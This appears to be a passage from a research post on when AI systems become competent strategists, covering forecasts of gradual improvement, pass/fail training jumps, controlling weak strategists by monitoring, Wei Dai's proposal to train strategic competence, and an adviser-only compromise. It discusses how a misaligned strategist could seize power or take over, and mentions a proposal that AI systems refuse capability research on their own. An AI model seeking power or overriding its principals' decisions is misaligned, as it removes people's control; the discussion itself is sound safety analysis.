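*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* expects strategic judgement to improve gradually, as driver assistance did before self-driving cars. The essay guesses that even if AI transforms the world within five years, building capable AI strategists and winning institutions' trust would take about three of those years. It also suggests measuring progress by testing forecasts, having systems play strategy games like Civilization, and asking them to predict what experts would conclude after careful thought. But a system trying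 to seize power wouldn't have to wait for institutions' trust unless its plan depended on people giving it authority.

Training that grades only the final result as pass or fail could produce a much faster change, because learning speeds up once some attempts succeed. At a success rate of 0.5%, 4% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. At a rate of 5%, 34% do, and at 20%, 83% do. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in six months. Once developers have trained a better model, they can run it everywhere the same day. A sudden jump could happen this way, but it would depend on a supply of training tasks, which strategy lacks.

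A long lag could also make the first competent AI strategist more dangerous. While strategy lagged, AI systems would keep improving at hacking, engineering and research, and companies would give them more of the economy to run. The first system to become a competent strategist would already have strong technical skills and wide access. If strategy improved alongside the other skills, people might meet a competent strategist while it was still too weak to do much damage.

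Whether the lag helps depends on what people do with it. Lee thinks a poor strategist would be easier to control through restrictions and monitoring, and hopes that a controlled system with superhuman engineering skill could help invent better alignment methods. Improving computer security is also mostly technical work with checkable results, so the systems would be good at it during the lag. But they would be equally good at making AI more capable. Because they would be poor strategists, they would also give poor advice about which to do first.

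### Should people make AI systems better strategists?

Wei Dai proposes to address this last problem by deliberately training AI systems in strategic competence. He hopes that sufficiently competent systems would realise that they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build more capable successors safely. They could then help people agree on a global pause, by argument and advice. Others have proposed that AI systems refuse on their own to do research that makes AI more capable, but Wei Dai prefers systems that work with people. He had earlier hoped to improve AI systems' philosophical competence so that they could guide people through the transition to advanced AI, but he now thinks this may be too hard.

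The plan requires the systems to be well aligned already, at least at around human level. Wei Dai himself warns that if they aren't, better strategy would help them take over. If *a* is the probability that they are aligned, *B* the benefit of better strategy when they are, and *H* the harm when they aren't, the training is worthwhile only if

*aB* > (1 − *a*)*H*

If the harm would be four times the benefit, people would need to be more than 80% confident that the systems were aligned.

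Some readers doubted the benefit. One pointed out that many strategically competent people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the rest of the world to cooperate. Good advice from AI systems might help if governments and companies trusted it more than advice from people with something to gain, but it would do little if they already understood the danger and each feared that the others wouldn't stop.

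Another reader thought better general reasoning might be enough. A model could recommend slowing down because the most knowledgeable people disagree about whether alignment is on track. If so, people could get much of the benefit without training models specifically in strategy, and without making misaligned systems more dangerous.

One compromise, based on Barak and Edelman's distinction between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive, is to use AI only as an adviser. It would recommend one decision at a time and explain how that decision would improve something measurable, such as market share, and people would make the choice. This limits what the system does, but it could still learn strategic planning, because an adviser that can explain why a rival's plan would fail already knows much of what it needs to make a better one.
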